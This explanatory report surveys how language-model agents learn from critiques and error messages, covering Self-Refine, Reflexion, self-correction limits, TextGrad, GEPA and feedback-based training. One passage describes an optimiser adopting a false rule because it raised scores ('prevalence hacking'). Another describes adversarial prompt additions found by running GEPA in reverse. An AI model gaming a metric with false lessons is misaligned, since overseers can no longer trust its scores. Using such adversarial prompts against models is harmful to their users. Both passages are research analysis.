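# Learning from natural-language feedback in large language model agents: what has been shown and what theory explains

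## What is language feedback, and what does it mean to learn from it?

Language feedback is text about an agent's attempt at a task, such as a critique, a correction, an error message or a hint. An agent is a system that acts in an environment and receives something back. The source of the feedback, called the critic, may be a person, another model or an ordinary program such as a compiler. Interest in the subject has grown with agents that run on large language models because, unlike most earlier learning systems, they can take in a sentence about what went wrong and use it in the next attempt.

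The usual alternative to learning from language feedback is reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a number, called the reward, after an attempt and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. When a teacher marks an essay, a grade of 4 out of 10 is a reward, while comments in the margin are language feedback.

### One failure, reported five ways

Suppose a coding agent working on an online shop's software has to write a function, `average_order`, that returns the mean value of a customer's orders. The agent writes code that adds up the order values and divides by the number of orders. The project's tests include a new customer with no orders, so the program divides by zero and crashes. The developers want the function to return 0 in that case, but nobody told the agent.

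| Form of the report | What the agent receives | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | Where the fault is, which input triggers it, what the developers want |
| Stack trace | Division by zero, line 12, in `average_order` | Which customers trigger it, what to return for them |
| Critique | "Line 12 divides by the number of orders, which is zero for a new customer." | What to return for a new customer |
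| Suggested fix | "If there are no orders, return 0 before you divide." | The code |
| Full solution | The corrected function | Nothing on this task, though perhaps the general lesson |

Real feedback can look much like the stack trace in the table. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems. One message from their environment contains a division-by-zero error, a line number and the input the program was processing when it crashed. Given that input, a competent programmer could write the critique without help.

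By a rough count, forms of feedback differ greatly in how much information they carry. A pass/fail score carries at most one bit, and usually less. If the agent fails a hard task 99% of the time, one more failure carries about 0.015 bits because it was expected. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of 64 lines, a correct line number carries six bits. Longer feedback is not always more informative, since a page of vague encouragement may contain nothing that helps the agent.

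Richer forms of feedback also require more knowledge from the critic. An interpreter produces a stack trace mechanically, so the trace accurately shows where the program crashed, though the programmer's mistake may be elsewhere. Writing a critique requires understanding the code, and suggesting a fix also requires knowing what the developers want. If a critic wrongly guessed that new customers should be left out of the report, even a clearly written suggestion would mislead the agent.

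### The feedback types of LLF-Bench

The standard vocabulary for these differences comes from *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of eight sets of tasks that range from writing poems and recommending films to parking a car and moving a robot arm. The agent gets an instruction, acts, and receives text feedback. The software also computes a reward at each step, which only the experimenters see and use to measure progress. A reward hidden from the agent in this way is called a latent reward.

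Cheng and colleagues borrowed their categories from research on education, which separates an evaluation of current performance, an explanation of past behaviour and a suggestion for the future. Splitting explanations and suggestions into positive and negative gives five types. For the coding agent they might read as follows:

- Reward: "Your patch failed the tests."
- Hindsight-negative, which explains why a past action was bad: "You divided without checking for an empty list, so the function crashed."
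- Hindsight-positive, which explains why a past action was good: "You were right to add up the orders first."
- Future-positive, which suggests an action: "Return 0 when there are no orders."
- Future-negative, which warns against one: "Don't hide the crash by catching the error."

Not everyone uses the labels in the same way. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses four of the five types, omitting future-negative. It classifies a correction of the agent's first mistake as hindsight-positive, but by the benchmark's definition a suggested fix looks more like future-positive feedback.

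Reinforcement learning is a special case of this set-up, in which the instruction is to maximise reward and the feedback only states the latest reward in words. Cheng and colleagues also point out that if a language model can tell from the instruction and the observations whether the agent has succeeded, the agent can ignore the feedback, give itself a reward of 1 or 0, and run ordinary reinforcement learning. Under that assumption, learning from language feedback is no harder than learning from a pass/fail reward, and the interesting question is how many fewer attempts the agent needs when it uses the feedback.

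To discourage agents from merely memorising phrasings, the benchmark has roughly 4 to 20 paraphrased templates for each message, and the software can choose among them at random. But the feedback comes from a program with privileged knowledge. In the household tasks, for instance, the program derives its feedback from an optimal sequence of actions that it already has. An agent that learns well on the benchmark shows that it can use good advice, which is a weaker result than showing that it can handle the feedback coding agents get in practice.

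### Learning from a number

Most of the mathematics in this field comes from reinforcement learning, so this report uses some of its terms. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its outputs. A thermostat's policy can be as simple as "heater on below 70°F", an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A language model's policy is a probability distribution over text given a prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, here one full version of `average_order`. If the policy produces a correct version with probability 0.25, about two rollouts in eight will pass.

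A policy gradient method changes the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its outputs) so that rollouts with better-than-expected rewards become more probable and the others less so. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, takes the average of a group of rollouts on the same task as the expectation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the version for pass/fail rewards. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$, gets the advantage

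$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

Two weaknesses follow from the formula. First, when all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and, as Hübotter and colleagues point out, learning stalls, even though the failures may have produced informative stack traces. Second, the advantage is the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout, so the line that correctly added up the orders is penalized as much as the line that divided by zero. The model can still learn to distinguish the two, but it needs many rollouts to average over.

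A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is the simplest in this family. The agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the action doesn't change the situation it faces in the next round. Lambert notes that the usual single-turn training of language models has this structure, since each episode consists of one prompt and one completion.

Regret is the total reward lost, over all rounds, by not having chosen the best action each time:

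$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(R_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[R_t]\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the reward of the best action and $R_t$ the reward in round $t$. Suppose three machines pay 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on average. A player who tries the worst twice, the middle one three times and the best five times has a regret of 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.6. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With a latent reward, regret is still well defined, but only an outside observer can compute it.

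### Where the lesson ends up

Suppose the coding agent now has the critique of line 12. The lesson can go to four main places, and what the agent has learned depends on which one.

Feedback in the prompt has the least permanent effect. The agent gives the model its failed function and the critique, then asks for another version. If the new version is better, that is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from text in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The improvement is lost when the text is removed.

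A memory lasts longer because the agent saves it to a file or database and loads it when a similar task comes up. In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish raw logs of past episodes, rules distilled from them, and reusable skills. For the coding agent, these might be a record of the crash, the note "check for empty lists before dividing", and a tested helper function that computes safe averages. Their example of raw storage is Reflexion, a 2023 agent that keeps written reflections on its failures. If the agent saves a wrong critique, it can keep causing errors long after the task that prompted it.

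Feedback can also lead to an edited program or prompt. A developer, or the model itself, might add a line about empty inputs to the agent's standing instructions, or change the surrounding code so that it tests every function on an empty list before submission. The survey describes a related case, Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward function for another learner as code and revises it after reading summaries of the training. A practical advantage of such edits is that a person can inspect and undo them.

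Finally, training can put the lesson into the model's weights, where it affects every later task and no longer takes up room in the prompt. One way to do this is distillation, which trains a model (the student) to match the outputs or probabilities of a better-informed one (the teacher). The teacher can be the same model with the critique added to its prompt, in which case the method is called self-distillation.

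Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)},$$

which is zero when the two agree everywhere. Say that at the start of line 12 the student gives the tokens `return` and `if` a probability of 0.5 each. With the critique in the prompt, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, since a check should come first. The divergence from student to teacher is then about 0.51 in natural-log units. In the opposite direction it is about 0.37, so the order matters, and methods differ in which order they use.

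Tayal and colleagues organise the whole field by when language acts and how long its effect lasts. They use the name "verbal reinforcement learning" for all of it, and sort the methods into three classes:

- Language as grounding signal defines the task before the agent starts: the goal, what the agent observes, what it can do, what counts as success.
- Language as deliberative feedback acts while the agent works, and changes its outputs without touching the weights. The effect normally lasts for one episode, or longer with a memory.
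- Language as learning signal acts during training and changes the weights.

Their example is also a coding agent. The description of a software issue sets the goal, error messages guide the revisions, and the record of successes and failures later becomes training data. The same stack trace can therefore be used first as deliberative feedback and then as a learning signal. Dividing the field by how feedback is used seems better than dividing it by who wrote the feedback, because the technical problems differ more between prompting and training than between human and machine critics. However, most of the grounding class falls outside language feedback in the sense used above, because a task description is not about an attempt.

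The survey orders training methods by how much of the feedback text they use. At one end, the model trains on the full critique together with the corrected answer. Other methods use feedback only to decide which of the model's own attempts to keep as training data, or convert a judgement of each reasoning step into a number. At the other end, methods keep only a preference, so "A is better than B because it handles the empty list" becomes "A is better than B".

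### Before language models

The idea of improving a program by telling it things is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed an "advice taker" that would reason in formal logic and be "improvable merely by making statements to it". He argued that a program must be able to be told something before it can learn it. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), an observer could interrupt a reinforcement learner with advice written in a small programming language. Good advice raised the learner's expected reward at whatever stage of training it was given. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014) gave a program the official manual of the strategy game Civilization II. The program learned from the game's own signals which sentences were relevant,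 and it won over 65% of games against the built-in opponent, 34 percentage points more than a similar player without the manual. *Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) is the closest of these to the present subject. Its learner answered questions, and a simulated teacher replied in ten different ways, such as saying "wrong", giving a hint or supplying the correct answer.

In Weston's experiments, a learner could learn to answer questions without receiving any rewards. It saw short stories, questions, answers of mixed quality and the teacher's replies, and it trained only to predict those replies. It then answered 98–100% of new questions correctly, compared with 20–29% for a method that imitates rewarded answers and so had nothing to imitate. Prediction works here because the learner has to work out the right answer to predict whether the teacher will say "right" or "wrong". More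 informative replies also helped, at least when few of the answers in the training data were correct. With only 1% correct, the prediction method reached 30% accuracy from yes/no replies, 66% from hints and 99% from corrections. With 10% correct, hints did as well as corrections. These were toy stories with a closed list of possible answers, and on a large set of questions about films, accuracy without rewards fell to 53–60%.

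Each of these systems had to learn what words meant while it learned the task, or avoided this by using a formal language. Cheng and colleagues give this as the main reason the problem had received little attention. Large language models can already interpret language before they learn a task, and research has since grown. Tayal and colleagues found that papers mentioning self-correction, verbal feedback and similar terms rose from a handful in early 2020 to several hundred.

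Theory lagged behind the experiments. Xu and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2025, acknowledged impressive empirical demonstrations but wrote that "a principled framing of these decision problems remains lacking". They proposed a formal model, yet in September 2026 the survey by Tayal and colleagues still listed formal guarantees among the things the field lacked. In practice, nobody could predict even roughly how many attempts a critique of line 12 would save the coding agent, or say under what conditions an agent that never sees its score can learn at all.

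## What can an agent learn from critiques while its weights stay fixed?

An agent with fixed weights can use a critique in two ways. It can try the same task again with the critique in its prompt, or it can rewrite text that it also uses on later tasks, such as its instructions or code. Retrying is the simpler option, and its two best-known versions both date from March 2023.

### Retrying with a critique in view

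In Self-Refine, a single model writes the answer, the critique and the revision. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave it a separate prompt for each job, with a few worked examples in each. If $x$ is the task, $y_t$ the attempt in round $t$ and $f_t$ the critique of that attempt, one round is

$$f_t = M(p_{\text{feedback}}, x, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}}, x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t).$$

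The revision prompt contains every earlier attempt and critique, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The process runs for at most four rounds and can stop sooner if the model reports nothing left to fix. In one example, the first attempt adds up the numbers from 1 to N with a loop. The critique is that this is slow, and the revision uses the formula N(N+1)/2 instead.

Madaan and colleagues tested the GPT models of the day on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. With GPT-4, evaluators preferred the refined version of a chat reply 74.6% of the time. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%, and its coverage of required concepts in a sentence-writing task rose from 15% to 45%. Its score on school mathematics barely improved, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critiques were the problem, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was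 that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain grew to more than 5 points.

They also varied the feedback. On code, ChatGPT scored 23.9 at the first attempt, 24.8 after revising without feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback ("improve the efficiency of the code") and 27.5 with specific feedback. About a quarter of this small gain of 3.6 points came from trying again. Specific feedback mattered far more when the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review. The model scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

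In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), one model attempts the whole task, a separate evaluator scores the attempt, and another model call turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson. The agent then starts the task over with its last one to three lessons in the prompt.

One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a set of simulated homes described in text. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug at desk 1, went to desk 2, and tried twice to use a lamp that wasn't there. It then wrote down that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial it went to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

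Over 12 trials, the Reflexion agent solved 130 of 134 such tasks. An agent that also restarted after failures but wrote no lessons scored 22 percentage points lower and stopped improving around the sixth trial. Reflexion also gained 20 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, it reached 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

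For programming, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own, ran them, and reflected on the failures until its code passed. This method depends heavily on the quality of the tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 (77.1% against 80.1%), because code that passed the agent's own tests was still wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online store. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent's reflections weren't helping it find better searches.

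Their most telling experiment used 50 hard problems in the language Rust:

| Version of the agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| Tests, but no written reflection | 60% |
| Reflection, but no tests | 52% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Each of these differences is four problems, so they are weak evidence on their own. But the third row suggests that reflection without a test can make results worse, because the agent couldn't tell when its code was already right and kept editing it.

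### Can a model correct itself without outside information?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that this was a general problem. Huang and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments on reasoning, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. They repeated the experiments with and without this help. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

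| Model and task | First answer | Retries, stopping when correct | Two retries without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A little algebra explains the pattern. Let $a$ be the accuracy of first answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that a retry fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after the retry is

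$$a(1-b) + (1-a)f,$$

which is an improvement only if $f/b > a/(1-a)$. At 95.5% accuracy, the model has to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it breaks right ones. Stopping when the answer is correct sets $b$ to zero, so retrying can't hurt.

Even random guessing would then raise accuracy, which could be mistaken for learning. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the options not yet rejected would correct half of them in two rounds, raising accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with its critiques, so the critiques contributed very little on this task.

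Huang and colleagues raised two further objections. First, several copies of a model that debate an answer do better than one copy answering once, but they also produce more responses. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on school maths and a simple majority vote scored 88.2%. Second, Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's coverage on the sentence-writing task from 44% to 67%, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the original prompt, the model scored 81.8% at the first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

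Later papers disagreed about whether models can correct themselves. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) claimed in its title that they can, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studied a "self-correction blind spot". By September 2026, the survey by Tayal and colleagues was closer to Huang's position. It reported that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises, especially if the model is small, and that self-review can't supply a fact the model lacks. A separately trained critic does improve reasoning, which suggests that the quality of the feedback is the main bottleneck. The survey also found that debate still did not reliably beat simpler single-agent methods.

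Models have improved a lot since 2023, so Huang's percentages are a poor guide to current models. The inequality still applies. A stronger model can spot more of its errors and leave more right answers alone, but it also has fewer errors to fix.

A critique's value therefore depends heavily on whether it contains anything new. The coding agent may well decide that its `average_order` function is fine after rereading it, but running the function on an empty list produces a crash the agent didn't know about. Reflexion's self-written tests fall in between, because the interpreter runs the code but the model guesses the expected results. An agent that wrongly expects an error message for a new customer will write a test that rejects the correct code.

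Tayal and colleagues point out that a model can receive an accurate error message from a tool and still misdiagnose the cause. Models also often fail to act fully on correct advice, a problem some researchers call feedback friction. Self-written critiques are most likely to help where checking an answer is much easier than writing one. For example, a model can check which required words are missing from a sentence, although a better first prompt may prevent the omissions with less computation.

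### Editing the prompt instead of the answer

A lesson written into an agent's instructions carries over to other tasks, whereas a successful retry fixes only one answer. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from writing code for a specialised AMD chip. GPT-4o had up to ten attempts at each program and received compiler errors and speed measurements after each attempt, but its programs used only 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. With a single improved prompt, the same agent reached 26.85%. The optimiser that wrote the prompt could look up sections of technical manuals relevant to each error, so the prompt passed on some of the manuals' content. Letting the agent consult the manuals while it worked, however, gave only 16.33%.

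Several systems now automate this kind of editing. TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2025, takes its design from the training of neural networks. Such training works out how each weight affects the error, using the chain rule of calculus, and moves the weight accordingly. TextGrad treats the prompt as the weight and replaces each derivative with a written critique. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, describe its update as three calls to a feedback model, after the agent has answered a small batch of questions:

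1. Compare the agent's answers with the correct ones and describe what went wrong.
2. Given this critique and the current prompt, describe how the prompt should change. This text is the "textual gradient".
3. Rewrite the prompt accordingly.

In the original set-up, the loop ran for 12 rounds with three examples in each. Users can set the loop to go back to the earlier prompt if the new one does worse on a separate validation set.

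Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, traced one edit through this cycle. The task, Web of Lies, is a set of logic puzzles in which people accuse each other of lying. The model must say whether each of three people tells the truth, and "unknown" is occasionally the right answer. In this variant, a critic model evaluated the attempts without seeing the correct answer.

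1. **Attempt.** The model answered "unknown" for all the people in question.
2. **Evaluation.** The critic gave a score of zero and declared that all three people tell the truth. This was wrong, since the puzzle leaves one person's status open.
3. **Critique of the answer.** The feedback model objected to a "premature declaration of 'unknown'" and added that such puzzles have definite answers.
4. **Critique of the prompt.** It recommended that the prompt should emphasise persistence and tell the solver never to give up before exhausting every possibility.
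5. **Edit.** The new prompt contained a section against accepting "unknown" prematurely, with the claim that the puzzles *always* have definite answers.
6. **Selection.** The optimiser tested new prompts on 50 validation puzzles and kept the best one only if it beat the old prompt.

The lesson is false, but it raised the score. When the model answers "unknown", it has usually stopped too early, so forbidding the answer helps more often than it hurts. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking. When the optimiser was given the true answers instead, it usually wrote more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". The model followed this advice only partly and scored lower. A rising score therefore shows that the prompt works on this distribution of puzzles, but not that the agent has learned how to solve them.

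Trace, which Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea to whole programs. Trace records how a program's parts produced the output. Its optimiser, OptoPrime, then gives this record and the feedback to an existing language model and asks for changes to the parts marked as editable. OptoPrime can therefore edit code as well as prompts, and doesn't need a separate critique for every step of the program.

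GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) combines written reflection with an evolutionary search. It starts from a system that may contain several prompts, for instance one that writes search queries and another that writes the final answer, and keeps a pool of candidate versions. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a candidate from the pool and one of the candidate's prompts to edit.
2. It runs the candidate on a small batch of training examples, and collects the record of each run, the score and any text from the evaluator, such as compiler errors or a list of unmet requirements.
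3. A language model reads all this and writes a new version of the prompt.
4. If the new version does better on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a larger set of examples and adds it to the pool.

GEPA keeps any candidate prompt that has the best score on at least one example, unless another candidate scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks a candidate to edit at random, favoring those that lead on more examples. A prompt with a mediocre average can survive because it solves a question that the others don't. In one experiment with the small model Qwen3 8B, this selection method mattered as much as the reflection loop. GEPA gained 12.4 points on average over four tasks, but only 6.1 when it always edited the best candidate so far.

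GEPA's prompts grow considerably as it optimises them. For the second search in HotpotQA, it started with "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query" and ended with a page of advice on looking for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the second should target the region. Optimising all the prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on HotpotQA from 38% to 69%.

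Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts weights based on scores. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, while GRPO raised it to 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The headline figure of "35x fewer" rollouts comes from the instruction-following task IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Most of GEPA's rollouts were used only to check candidate prompts, and between 79 and 737 were used for learning.

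This is strong evidence that text can be an efficient way to learn. However, GRPO raised the HotpotQA score by only one point and slightly lowered the IFBench score, so it was hardly learning on those tasks, and the ratio of rollouts doesn't show how much more efficient text is in general. The rollout count also excludes the model calls GEPA uses for reflection. On competition mathematics, GRPO did better, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. A clearer advantage of text is that it can be moved between models. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points when used unchanged, whereas weight changes can't be transferred to a different model in this way.

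*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses a simpler loop. It keeps one best version of a text, asks a model for an improvement, and has an evaluator compare the two. The evaluator returns its preference and an explanation, which always goes into the history given to the model next time, even if the new version loses. When the text is a prompt, the method produces the explanation by sorting training examples according to which prompt succeeded and asking a model to guess what distinguishes the groups. It keeps only the guesses that pass a statistical test, to guard against basing a rule on a single failure.

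| Method | What the editing model receives | What it edits next | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | – | – | 52.7 |
| Trace | Record of the run and feedback | Latest version | 57.9 |
| TextGrad | Critique of the answers, turned into a critique of the prompt | Latest version, or an earlier one if validation scores fall | 61.1 |
| Feedback Descent | Explanations of all past comparisons | Best version so far | 66.6 |
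| GEPA | Records, scores and evaluator's text for one small batch | A version that leads on at least one example | 67.0 |

The last column averages GPT-4.1 Mini's results on the four tasks that both Agrawal and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used. The ranking may not hold elsewhere. When Ding and colleagues compared methods on six tasks with GPT-4o-mini, TextGrad averaged 73.0, GEPA 72.1, and their own variant of TextGrad 74.6. On HotpotQA, GEPA trailed TextGrad by 47.6 to 49.5, although it had led by 69.0 to 62.3 in the GEPA paper. Agrawal's and Ding's teams each found their own method best, so small gaps in such tables deserve little weight.

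Feedback Descent also works on texts that aren't instructions. Lee and colleagues used it to design molecules, written as strings of characters, that should bind to one of six proteins while resembling usable drugs. The feedback listed each molecule's chemical properties, similar known compounds and details of the simulated binding. For three of the six proteins, the best molecule after 1,000 steps scored higher than all 260,155 molecules in a reference database. The scores are computer predictions, so they don't show that the molecules would work in a laboratory.

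### How far does the comparison with gradients hold?

The names TextGrad and Feedback Descent both invite a comparison with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. If the comparison held closely, a large body of mathematics about speed and convergence would apply to written feedback. Lee and colleagues prove a result of this kind under idealised assumptions. Suppose that each text corresponds to a point $z$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, with a smooth quality function $r(z)$, and that feedback supplies a direction which on average equals $\alpha$ times the true gradient, with noise of relative size $\sigma$. With a suitable step size, each step then multiplies the expected distance from the best possible quality by at most

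$$1 - \frac{\mu}{L}\cdot\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Here $L$ limits how abruptly the slope can change, and $\mu$ measures how steep the function remains away from the optimum. If $L$ is ten times $\mu$ and the noise is as large as the signal, the factor is 0.95, and about 90 steps remove 99% of the shortfall. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so under these idealised assumptions a complicated text is no harder to improve than a simple one.

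That conclusion requires feedback about every dimension at once. If each critique addresses only one randomly chosen aspect, the same proof gives a number of steps proportional to $d$. Lee and colleagues contrast their result with an exponential slowdown for methods that see only scores, but they prove that slowdown only for exhaustive grid search and for picking the best of many random samples. A learner with only scores could instead estimate the slope by changing one coordinate at a time, which takes a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $d$. Words therefore have a theoretical advantage over scores, but a smaller one than "exponential" suggests.

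Lee and colleagues accept that the assumptions don't describe real text. They write that optimisation with written feedback "does not have convergence guarantees in the same way that gradient descent does". HELiX, an algorithm from Xu and colleagues, does have a guarantee, but it relies on different assumptions. Smoothness, the assumption that a small edit has a small effect, looks especially doubtful. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. A prompt with irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut the model's accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

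Gradients can also be averaged. Averaging the gradients of $m$ independent examples divides the variance by $m$, as opposite errors cancel. Ding and colleagues tested whether larger batches help TextGrad in the same way, using algebra problems with GPT-4o-mini as the solver and GPT-4o as the critic. When every update used all the training examples, accuracy peaked at 50 examples and then fell, well before the text exceeded the model's limit at about 110 examples. Batches of 10, drawn from 350 examples, beat the best full-batch run by more than a point.

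The sample critiques suggest why accuracy falls. With five examples, the agent sometimes gets everything right, so the critic has nothing to suggest. With ten, the advice tends to be specific and usable. With 100, it becomes a long list of demands that can change direction from one round to the next. In one run, the critic asked for detailed working, including every intermediate step, in rounds 2 and 4, then complained in round 6 that the prompt encouraged too much detail. Opposite instructions don't cancel out as opposite numbers do, so the model is left with a contradiction. These selected examples don't show how often this happens, but they are consistent with the fall in accuracy.

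Small batches make optimisation unstable. In one run with five examples per batch, validation accuracy differed by more than 20 points between rounds 24 and 56. To address this, Ding and colleagues borrowed momentum from gradient descent, where it carries information from earlier steps into the current one. Their optimiser samples several past prompts, favouring those with high validation scores, tests them on a fresh small batch, and in the simplest variant edits the best one. This raised TextGrad's average by one to two points. The method has little in common with ordinary momentum, because it doesn't accumulate a direction across steps, and is closer to GEPA's search through a pool of candidates.

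Melcer and colleagues tested the analogy more directly. A neural network trained by gradient descent on wrong labels will learn them, so they replaced the correct answers in the optimiser's training feedback with incorrect ones. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert science questions, Web of Lies and an arithmetic task with invented operators, and found no significant loss of accuracy on any of the three. Leaving the correct answer out lowered accuracy on Web of Lies, but not significantly on the other tasks.

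They also trained for 100 rounds on the same 30 questions. Training accuracy after ten passes through the questions was about the same as after one, whereas gradient descent would be expected to overfit, with accuracy on those questions climbing while accuracy on new ones stalls or falls. When the labels were consistently wrong, training never produced prompts that reproduced them. A single request to improve the prompt based on the evaluation did about as well as the gradient-like three-call structure, except on Web of Lies, where the three-call structure was better.

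Much of the improvement seems to come from general advice (reason step by step, keep within the length limit, don't give up) together with a selection step that keeps the prompts that work. On two of the three tasks, asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples produced a significant gain, although optimisation with feedback was often better. Trying more candidates also helped on Web of Lies, where choosing the best of five proposed prompts on validation data beat accepting each new prompt automatically, but testing only one proposal did not.

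The experiments used one model, and results varied so much that even the larger comparisons, with 30 runs per condition, could reliably detect only large effects. The comparisons with a validation step had about a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. The experiments found no significant harm from wrong labels, but this doesn't show that labels don't matter.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite for molecules. The average score was 9.91 with full feedback, 8.17 when the model learned only whether each new molecule was better, and 7.81 when the explanations were shuffled between molecules. Shuffled explanations did worse than sampling many molecules with no feedback, which scored 8.13. One protein accounts for nearly half of the gap between full feedback and the better-or-worse signal, but full feedback scored higher on all six proteins.

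The most likely explanation for the difference is the model's existing knowledge. A capable model can supply most of the advice that helps with exam-style questions, so a mistaken critique may still prompt it to write something useful. Without feedback, it can't infer how a particular molecule scored in a simulation, which property lowered the score, or that `average_order` should return 0 for a new customer. General advice about careful coding would lead the agent to check for empty lists, but only the developers' feedback could specify what to return, and if that feedback were wrong, the agent would learn the wrong value.

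## How are critiques turned into changes in a model's weights?

Editing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Training has to change them if the coding agent is to write a correct `average_order` on its first attempt, without a critique or special instructions. An obvious approach is to have the agent attempt each task, read a critique and try again, using reinforcement learning to reward success on both attempts. This teaches the agent to revise well, but it often barely improves the first attempt.

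To see why, let $x_0$ be the task, $y_0$ the first attempt and $c_0$ the critique. The second attempt $y_1$ comes from the same policy $\pi$, but with a longer prompt $x_1$ that contains all three. If $y_1$ succeeds, reinforcement learning makes it more probable after $x_1$. Nothing directly makes it more probable after $x_0$, which is all the agent has when there is no critic. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, separate the two objectives:

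$$J_{\text{multi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r_0 + r_1], \qquad J_{\text{single}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_0)}[R(x_0,y)].$$

Here $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the rewards of the two attempts, and $R(x_0,y)$ is the reward of an answer written without feedback. Training on the first objective can encourage bad first attempts. In Song's implementation, a first attempt gets some credit for the success of the second, so training may make a failed first attempt more probable if the critique leads to a successful second one.

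The gap between first and second attempts can be large. Song and colleagues trained a model on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. Two-attempt GRPO brought second attempts to 64% correct but first attempts to only 35%, slightly below the 37% from ordinary GRPO without feedback. On a route-finding puzzle, second attempts reached 84% and first attempts 38%. The one clear exception was Binary Matrix, where the model computes distances in a grid and two-attempt training raised first attempts to 95%, compared with 12.5% for ordinary GRPO. Both attempts use the same weights, so a skill can carry over from one prompt to the other, but the objective doesn't ensure that it will.

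### Training on revisions

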